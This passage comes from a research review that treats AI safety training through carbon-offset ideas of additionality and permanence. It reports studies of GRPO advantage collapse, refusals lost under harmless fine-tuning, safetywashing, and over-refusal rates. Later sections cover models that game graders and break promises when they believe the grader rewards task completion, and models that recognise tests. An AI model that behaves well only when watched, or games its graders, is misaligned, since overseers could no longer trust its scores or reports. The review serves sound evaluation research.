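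| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 16.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 6.27% |

Plain GRPO made Qwen3-4B slightly worse than no safety training, solely because of its results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers on that test rose from 8.3% to 32.0%, while it fell by about 6 and 9 points on the other two harm tests. GRPO helped the other three models, but the larger DeepSeek model went from refusing 0.4% of harmless requests to 25.6%.

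Chen and colleagues also describe a second failure, in which a model keeps giving unsafe answers to difficult prompts but gives a wider variety of them. They call it "unsafe diversification" and trace it to two terms that GRPO often includes besides the reward. One penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy, and the other rewards it for varied answers. When all the advantages are zero, only these two terms remain. If the model can reach only unsafe answers, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

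(its probability under the reference policy)<sup>α</sup>, with α = *k* / (*k* + *h*),

where *k* is the weight on staying close to the reference policy and *h* is the weight on variety. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is one half. If the reference policy gives one unsafe answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the new policy gives them 75% and 25% of the time. The model has changed without becoming any safer.

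This second failure is probably less general than the first because it requires a reward for variety, which many developers leave out. Polezhaev and colleagues used neither extra term when they trained their advisor. With no reward for variety, α is 1 and this pressure disappears, but each answer in a group of eight unsafe answers still has an advantage of zero.

Finer scores don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a grader gives seven unsafe answers 0.10 and a slightly milder one 0.12. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so the milder answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully safe answer would have received in its place. Training then strongly reinforces the milder answer, even though it is still unsafe.

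### Showing the model a safe answer

Beacon makes four changes to plain GRPO:

1. Within each group, it pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and keeps the three-quarters of pairs that differ most.
2. For every harmful prompt, it also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer, including the reasoning that leads to it.
3. It scores answers to harmful prompts on safety alone. For harmless prompts, it uses the safety score or the average of safety, usefulness and honesty, whichever is lower, so a needless refusal can't score well.
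4. On harmless prompts, it penalizes the model for moving away from its behavior before safety training.

The second change addresses all-unsafe groups most directly, because the model can learn by imitating the reference answer even when all the rewards are the same. It also changes the reference from the model's past behavior, which a contrastive reward uses, to an example of what the model ought to do.

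Beacon reduced the average error by 18 to 33 points compared with the models before safety training, and scores on math and science tests rose slightly. On Qwen3-8B, human graders found an error of 1.94%, close to the automatic graders' 1.88%. Three methods designed to fix advantage collapse in other settings had errors of 16.1% to 16.5% on the same model, no better than plain GRPO. A nonzero signal doesn't seem to be enough if it still comes only from comparing the model's own answers with each other.

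It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the safe answers. Removing them from the full method raised Qwen3-8B's error from 1.88% to 4.68%, and removing the filtering of answer pairs raised it to 5.42%. In a simpler version with only the filtering, adding the safe answers cut the error from 5.16% to 2.36% and raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%. But filtering alone brought the error far below plain GRPO's 15.52%, even though it can't create a signal in a group where every reward is the same.

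The figures for these partial versions aren't quite consistent either. The version with a 2.36% error also refused 14.4% of harmless requests. That alone would add 3.6 points to an average over four tests, so the 2.36% can't be the same average as in the main results.

Chen and colleagues took their safe answers from ThinkSafe, a method that trains models to imitate such answers without reinforcement learning. On the two Qwen models, ThinkSafe's error was 5.05% and 4.50%, which is most of the reduction that Beacon achieved. On the DeepSeek models, its error was 29.46% and 19.09%, much worse than Beacon's. Good examples may be nearly enough for some models, while others seem to gain a lot from reinforcement learning.

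In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 reworded ones that it answered. Nearly all the sampled responses to the first set were refusals, and nearly all those to the second were harmful answers, so both sets gave almost no signal. GRPO still raised the refusal rate on the reworded requests from 0% to 48%. A model that almost never refuses will still do so occasionally, and a lone refusal in a group of eight gets the full +2.65.

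To make the refusals reliable, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many more responses, kept the best refusals and trained the model to imitate them. If no sample contained a refusal, another model wrote one. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to prevent needless refusals. The final model refused none of 100 harmless requests, but its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

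### The same zero for opposite behavior

Relative credit is zero both for a model that is always safe on a prompt and for one that is always unsafe. Zero is correct as a measure of improvement over the model's current average. A factory that burns all its waste gas and one that releases it all have also both improved by nothing if neither has changed since last year. But GRPO trains the model using the same number, so it treats the two cases alike, even though a prompt the model always answers safely may need no more training and one it always answers unsafely needs the most.

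A frozen reference distinguishes a group of eight safe answers from a group of eight unsafe ones. If the starting model was safe 90% of the time and the developer uses that rate as the baseline instead of the group's average, each safe answer earns +0.1 and each unsafe answer earns −0.9. Training on the unsafe group would make the sampled answers less likely, but it wouldn't push the model toward safe answers in particular, so some of the probability could go to unsafe answers that weren't sampled.

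The developer can keep GRPO's group average for training and still use the original scores to tell prompts with only safe answers from prompts with only unsafe ones. The developer can drop the safe prompts from the batch, as in DAPO, if the model stays safe on them without further reward. For the unsafe prompts, the developer can use supervised training on a safe answer from another model or a person.

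## What happens to safe behavior that earns no further reward

The main objection to crediting only improvements is that people who use a model need it to be safe, regardless of what made it safe. Under such a rule, a model earns nothing for refusals it already gives reliably, and those refusals may fade while training rewards something else, such as solving math problems.

The objection is strong against rules that compare a model with its own past, but weaker against additionality itself, because preventing a decline can be additional. REDD+ projects, for example, earn credits for preventing deforestation. Suppose a model is safe 99% of the time, and a round of math training would cut that to 60%. If a safety reward keeps the rate at 99%, the improvement over the model's past is zero, but the improvement over the counterfactual is 39 percentage points. How much credit maintaining safe behavior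 deserves depends on how fast that behavior would fade without the reward.

### Credited carbon that burns

In the carbon offset market, this problem is called permanence. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has effectively permanent consequences, but a forest can burn a few years after its owner sells the credits. California therefore requires forest projects to set aside roughly 20% of their credits in a buffer pool, a shared reserve that covers later losses. Monitoring continues after the sale. *Nearly a third of California’s forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke* (Badgley, 2023) describes a project that had just reported its third consecutive net loss of carbon.

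According to *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, fires used up nearly a fifth of the pool in less than a decade, which was at least 95% of what projects had contributed to cover all fires for 100 years. By the same study's calculations, a single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything set aside for diseases and insects. By November 2023, nearly a third of the pool was gone.

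A reserve based on past losses can be too small if the risk is growing. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Risks Challenge Forest Carbon Offsets* reports that risk estimates based on historical conditions differ greatly from projections that include climate change. In parts of Idaho, Southern California, Arizona and New Mexico, the projected chance of a major wildfire loss within a century was above 80%.

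Monitoring suits AI better than the buffer pool does. An extra refusal can't make up for a harmful answer to someone else in the way that a ton of carbon stored in one forest can make up for a ton that burns in another. A buffer pool also works only if most projects survive, and one round of training can weaken a model's refusals on every kind of harmful request at once. The nearest equivalent would be to withhold part of a developer's credit until the model passes the same safety tests after later training.

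### Safety lost in harmless training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, could make a model less safe even when the examples were harmless. Newer experiments show that this can take very little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

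| Model | Before | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% |

A perfect score beforehand gave almost no protection. Both models with 256 extra safety examples started at 0% and ended up worse than the versions without them.

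However, the training also hurt Llama's general performance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, barely better than guessing, after 5,000. The results for Qwen are more convincing because its MMLU score fell by less than five points after 100 examples. With LoRA, a gentler method that trains a small set of added weights, Llama gave unsafe answers 2.4% of the time after 100 examples and 44.8% of the time after 5,000.

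The lost refusals were easy to restore. After training on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each response with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, although the version with 256 still gave unsafe answers 34.9% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer acts on this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this conclusion, finding that the model's internal representation of the request survives.

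How much safe behavior a model keeps also depends on the new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three harmless tasks. The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after math training and 46.4% after coding, but only 6.2% after learning to classify movie reviews.

Reinforcement learning seems to weaken safe behavior less than imitation does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song et al., 2025) compared Qwen models before and after training on reasoning. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points in models trained to imitate worked solutions, but fell by about 3 points in models rewarded for correct answers and penalized for drifting from the starting model.

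That second average masks a rise in harmful answers from one model because it also includes a math model that was unsafe to begin with. The math model gave harmful answers to 62.6% of requests in the largest test set. After reinforcement learning, two versions of it gave harmful answers to 52.6% and 38.0%, while a 32-billion-parameter chat model that started out much safer went from 9.9% to 15.7% on the same 1,000 requests. The chat model's rise is too large to be plausibly due to chance, though its results on four smaller sets barely changed. Two versions of the same chat model trained by imitation did worse, at 27.5% and 50.3%. Other teams had trained those two on their own data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

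Cho and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if the answers to a prompt that earn the reward are just as safe as the others. A math reward should satisfy this condition on harmful requests, because it never applies to them. But the proof treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to solve equations can change how it answers a question about poison.

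### The drift penalty on prompts a model always passes

When every response in a group earns the same reward, group-relative training gets no signal from the rewards, but the penalty for drifting from the reference policy still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty dominated the update on math problems where a small Qwen model's responses all earned the same reward. The set mixed problems the model always solved with ones it never solved. The study didn't test refusals, but the update contains the same terms whatever the prompt is about.

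A simple case shows what the penalty could do to safety. Let *p* be the probability that the model responds safely to a prompt, *q* the same probability under the reference policy, and β the weight on the penalty. If a safe response earns 1 and an unsafe one 0, training on the reward minus the penalty settles where

*p* / (1 − *p*) = e<sup>1/β</sup> × *q* / (1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.9 and β = 0.5, *p* settles at about 98.5%. If the developer then stops the reward but keeps the penalty, the factor e<sup>1/β</sup> disappears and *p* drifts back to 90%. The penalty therefore slowly undoes the improvement if the reference policy dates from before safety training, but helps preserve it if the developer saves a new reference afterwards.

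Penalties are often much weaker than in this example. Cho and colleagues used weights of 0.001 and 0.0001, so any return to unsafe behavior would be slow. Group-relative training also limits this return unless the developer permanently removes the prompt from the training set. As the model becomes less safe, more groups contain an unsafe response, and each of those groups restores the reward signal.

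### Rewarding answers that were already right

One way to get a signal from such prompts is to reward the model for passing them anyway. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose a method called RL-ZVP. It replaces the zero advantage of each token, or piece of text, with

- α × *H* if every response in the group is right
- −α × (*H*<sub>max</sub> − *H*) if every response is wrong.

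Here *H* measures how uncertain the model was when it chose the token, *H*<sub>max</sub> is the highest uncertainty in that response, and α sets the strength. A right answer therefore earns the most credit at its uncertain tokens. A wrong answer loses the least credit at those tokens, so the model is freer to try other approaches.

On six math tests, RL-ZVP beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.8 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On three of the tests, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with the full method, 47.3% without the signal from always-passed prompts, and 46.8% with GRPO. Removing that signal eliminated most of the gain, and removing the signal from always-failed prompts eliminated nearly as much. The signal's strength, α, also needs careful tuning. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 eliminated the gain, and at 0.30 the model did worse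 than with GRPO.

*Beyond Entropy* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from RL-ZVP over GRPO. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter math model and counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. Both methods averaged 61.0% on four math tests. On the science test GPQA, RL-ZVP scored 56.7% and GRPO 64.5%.

RL-ZVP rewards behavior the model already shows, so it would violate a strict additionality rule. But these experiments can't show whether such rewards preserve that behavior, because they measure how well models do on new math and science questions, not whether the models would have lost existing abilities without the rewards. Le and colleagues list safety training among the uses they haven't tested.

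### Replaying examples and limiting drift

For safety, the best-tested remedies come from research on continual learning, which tries to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum and colleagues compared several during the math training that had left Llama 2 giving unsafe answers 66.0% of the time. Three of the methods minimize

error on the new task + λ × drift from the safe model,

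where λ sets how much drift matters. They differ in where they measure the drift. A fourth method, A-GEM, compares each update with the one that would best preserve the stored safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part.

| Method | What it uses to protect safety | Unsafe answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| DER | Drift in the model's outputs on 250 stored safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |
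| A-GEM | Conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| LwF | Drift in the model's internal activity on the math problems | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| EWC | Drift in the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

The two methods that keep safety examples worked best. The result for Dark Experience Replay (DER) suggests that developers should measure drift on the behavior they want to preserve. It doesn't show that replay beats penalties in general, because DER combines replay with a drift penalty. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) uses the safety data only to decide which weights to protect, and it prevented only about a third of the damage.

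A-GEM comes closest to rewarding safety only when it is at risk, because it changes an update only when it would worsen performance on the stored examples. But when a tenth of the new training data was harmful, the share of unsafe answers rose to 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for DER.

Replay also has the drawback of more unnecessary refusals. In the runs with harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for the LwF model and 1.3% for the unprotected model, though the unprotected model refused few requests of any kind. LwF's rates of unsafe answers are identical in the clean and contaminated results for all three tasks, which may be a reporting error. When the harmful share of the data doubled to a fifth, LwF's rate of unsafe answers rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

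### Testing again and resuming credit

A third remedy is to stop rewarding prompts the model has mastered, test them again later, and return them to training if failures reappear. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) keeps mastered prompts in a queue for review. A prompt leaves the queue if every response is right at the next review, and goes back for another review if some are wrong. Of 1,275 reviews, 269 (21.1%) found a mixture of right and wrong responses. Every response was right in the other 1,006, so the model did not fail completely in any review.

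Some of these relapses may be bad luck. If a model's true success rate stayed at 97% and each review used eight responses, about 22% of reviews would include at least one wrong response. Luck can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trained models to fix software, retired a task once all eight attempts succeeded. A task the model solves only 80% of the time has a 17% chance of passing that test each time it comes up.

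Later in that experiment's training, the model still scored about 0.95 on samples of retired tasks from two collections, compared with 0.43 and 0.30 on tasks still in training. Hard tasks are more likely to stay in training, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of retirement. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) is less encouraging, reporting that during ordinary reinforcement learning on math, the model kept improving on some of its training problems while getting worse at others, which limited the overall gain.

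Refusals may need more training to maintain than coding skills. Training on similar tasks probably helps a model keep its skill at a retired coding task, but math problems give it no practice at refusing. None of these re-testing experiments measured safety, so the case for using the method on safe behavior rests on the erosion results and on how quickly Guo and colleagues restored lost refusals.

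Re-testing retired prompts fits additionality because it provides a dynamic baseline. A retired prompt earns no reward, so the model's behavior on it shows roughly what happens without one, much as a control plot shows what happens to a forest without payments. If the model stays safe, further reward would probably change little. If failures reappear, the estimated counterfactual has worsened, and credit should resume because a reward can now make a difference. The control is imperfect because rewards for similar prompts can also keep the model safe on the retired ones.

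This may also reduce needless refusals, because the developer would replay safety examples only where the model had started to fail. The reviews need enough samples to catch a moderate decline. If the share of safe responses to a prompt falls from 99% to 90%, a sample of eight responses has a 57% chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of 32 has a 97% chance. With 32 responses, a prompt still at 99% would also go back into training 28% of the time, but this would waste little more than some computing time.

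Waiting for failures is acceptable only if they happen in tests. The developer has to finish the reviews and any repairs before releasing the model, and repeat them after each later round of training. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would need to test every customer's version, since fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can undo the safety training.

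## Separating a safety method's effect from what would have appeared anyway

Developers often compare a new model's safety scores with those of an earlier release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with a new test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is very hard or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This 48-point improvement combines the effects of everything that changed between the two models. Safety training may have caused it, but Astra might also have done better because it was more capable, because pretraining gave it a better starting point, or because it recognized the test.

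### Scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as math and common-sense reasoning. Rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
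2. Find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. This is the capability score, and it captured 71% of the variation in the test results.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher number means safer.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which compares rankings. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

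| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
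| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA ranked the models much as another capability test would have. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measure capability. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim progress on safety only when safety improves more than it would have from general progress alone.

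The result can depend on the metric as well as the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, is the calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, a difference due entirely to the second model's higher accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier measure correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

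A benchmark that correlates with capability may still measure something that matters. A model that repeats fewer myths gives people better answers, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark can capture a real safety property, but they expect the property to improve as models grow, so they would rather researchers work on problems that growth won't fix. This additionality argument seems sensible for choosing research projects, but it is weaker for judging a particular method, because even a correlation of 0.8 leaves about 36% of the variation in the models' ranks unexplained. A good method could still lift a model well above others that are equally capable.

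Safety training might also explain part of the correlations, if the companies with the most capable models do the most of it. But TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 0.70 among base models, which have had only pretraining, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

When more capable models tend to score worse on a safety measure, a before-and-after comparison can miss an improvement. For example, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so a developer who releases a much more capable model with the same sycophancy score as the last one has probably prevented a rise in sycophancy.

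### Correlations that did not last

Correlations across a few dozen models are fragile. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with the general knowledge test MMLU, but the correlation was only 0.16 when the score counted just how often a model recognized safe records as safe. On the first nine models, the same score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU.

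They also saw an apparent trade-off between recognizing safe records and refusing or failing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random seven-model samples from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

R-Judge's official score, F1, has a simpler problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

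2π / (1 + π).

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer could therefore improve a poor F1 score by making the model do the same.

Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models by this measure, but it was also one of the least capable. Its score doesn't show how much was due to refusing and how much to failing.

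To control for capability, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on two safety tests, subtracted the rank predicted by each model's knowledge scores, and correlated the remainders. AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and some correlation is expected because both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests. But the result suggests that a safety benchmark can measure something that MMLU and GPQA don't.

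The same subtraction gives a rough estimate for a single model, with equally capable models as the baseline. If those models average 80 on a safety test and the new one scores 88, it scores 8 points higher than its capability would predict. Those 8 points could still come from its pretraining data or some other difference between the models, rather than the safety method.

### Different starting points

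In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues measured how far pretraining alone can move a safety score. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, and varied only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The documents included imitation research papers, news articles and science fiction.

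They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options. The misaligned option would help an AI system deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down, and the aligned option would not. All four models next received the same training, in which they imitated good conversations and learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option when the prompt described the model as an AI.

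| Pretraining data | Before later training | After later training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% | −3.7 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | +0.5 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% | −24.0 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% | +3.2 |

The choice of pretraining data moved the starting point by more than 40 points before the models received any reward. Under a before-and-after baseline, the later training would get credit for 24 points in the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI, but would appear to make the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI slightly worse. The wording of the prompts could explain much of the changes of three or four points, but not much of the 24-point change.

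The scenarios in the table came from the same articles as the synthetic documents, so the models might have learned specific answers. Tice and colleagues also tested the models on scenarios from textbooks they had kept out of the documents. On these, the model with good examples chose the misaligned option 6% of the time before later training and 10% after. The model with ordinary text chose it 40% of the time before and 39% after.

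Oddly, training on documents about badly behaved AI led to a better final model than training on ordinary text did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to correct. Timing seems to matter. When they added such documents only in a short stage at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 73.5% of the time before later training and 47.5% after.

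The experiment included only one training run per version, so the results don't show how much two identical runs would differ. The later training also targeted dangerous requests and toxic language more than deception or power-seeking, and it didn't include reinforcement learning. A developer with better-chosen safety data might have reduced the differences much further. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that starting points differ than that later training can't overcome those differences.

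### A comparison model without the safety method

The common remedy is to train a comparison model in the same way but without the safety method. This model plays the role of a matched control plot in a forest study. But two training runs can share a starting model, most of their data and a computing budget, so unlike plots of forest, they also match on features that nobody recorded.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in their 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with realistic conversations and rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on standard data.

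The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 independently designed tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Other versions of the model helped identify the cause.

| What replaced 5% of the standard data | Result against the comparison model |
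|---|---|
| Conversations in 12 fields, rewarded for beneficial traits | Significantly better on 7 of 10 selected tests |
| The same conversations, rewarded for general helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of the 10 |
| Beneficial traits, but no health or science conversations | Similar gains on health tests |
| Beneficial traits in health conversations only | Better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health |

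The helpfulness version shows that the conversations alone didn't cause the improvement. The health-only version shows that the effect can spread to other kinds of tasks. Its new data contained no coding, yet it avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the comparison model.

Refusals explain some of the gains. On the safety tests, the model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of the time and the comparison model 13.2%. In everyday chat, the first refused 2.7% of the time and the second 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model had refused, the model trained on beneficial traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

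The model also became more capable, gaining 4.7 points on the science test GPQA and 7.1 on a software engineering test, so giving both runs the same amount of compute didn't keep their capabilities equal. The safety gains still count as additional because the comparison model didn't have them, but some may have come from greater capability rather than better values.

One of the study's experiments used a weaker comparison. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice, then measured the damage to their behavior elsewhere with a general test of misalignment. The score fell by 0.08 in the model trained on beneficial traits and by 0.36 in a model saved before reinforcement learning. The second model lacked both the standard reinforcement learning and the new rewards, so either could explain the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. A comparison with the standard run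 would have isolated the effect of the new rewards.

### Behaving well because a grader wants it

A comparison model can show that a safety method improved behavior in tests, but not why the model behaves well in them. The model might be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it expects a grader to reward honesty. Both motives produce the same score whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

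Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety evaluator Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it as follows:

1. Choose two incompatible behaviors, A and B, such as two ways of writing the same piece of code.
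2. Write thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader prefers A and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers B. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Take two copies of the same model and train each on one set. The documents describe only what the parties prefer, so the copies have no example of a model's response to imitate.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often they do A.
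5. Subtract one rate from the other:

gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B.

If the copies do A 70% of the time when the grader prefers it and 40% of the time when the leadership prefers it, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that always followed the leadership would have a gap of −100 points.

The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want. If they covered only the grader's preference, a well-meaning model might adopt it, assuming users wanted the same thing. Early experiments had this problem. Training the belief into the model also works better than stating it in the prompt, since a model may disbelieve the prompt or treat it as a test.

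Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three coding style choices, including single versus double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew from early to late in training. The gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tests, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones.

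They then applied the method to honesty. A model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

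The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one when the model believes that graders reward honesty, but much less honest when it believes the opposite. A test that happened to suggest that graders reward honesty would therefore have shown an improvement over the training run, even as the model's honesty came to depend more on that suggestion. The gap between the two beliefs also grew on a second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

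There are two reasons for some caution about the numbers. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent, so the training changed more than the intended belief. Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found that none adequately explained the trend.

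The method mostly worked on models with known tendencies. The average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. In a version of Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. A model trained to please users still favored the grader slightly on three of four tests. The original model already favored the grader, so a change between two versions is easier to interpret than the size of a single gap.

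### Changing the prompt to find the cause

A simpler experiment changes only the prompt. If a model behaves safely only because a prompt looks like a test, removing the clues that it is a test should change the model's behavior. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that runs such experiments automatically. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a second model flags anything unexpected. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs after each one. An independent judge reviews whether the results support the agent's explanation.

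In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because the names in the code were misleading. If so, different names should prevent the error, and CHIVE can test this by changing them. The measured change is more reliable than the written explanation, which Karvonen and colleagues don't treat as established fact.

The researchers used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Agents that could also use one of the tools predicted no better than the agent with only the transcript. The tools often detected both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but the transcript usually showed these too. The tools almost never detected whether the feature caused the behavior.

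In its system cards, which report on a new model's tests and risks, Anthropic uses such tools to support claims about what a model believed when it misbehaved. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of these case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so they lack a baseline for measuring what the tool added. The behaviors in CHIVE were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may do better on deliberate deception. Until someone shows that they do, Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

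Editing a prompt to remove signs of a test may also make the request shorter, vaguer or less alarming. A second edit that changes the prompt by about as much but keeps those signs would help separate the effect of removing them from the effect of the other changes.

### Models that recognize the test

Current models often notice that someone is testing them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognizes tests and reasons about being graded at significant rates, and doesn't always put either into words. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but it also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its better scores might reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

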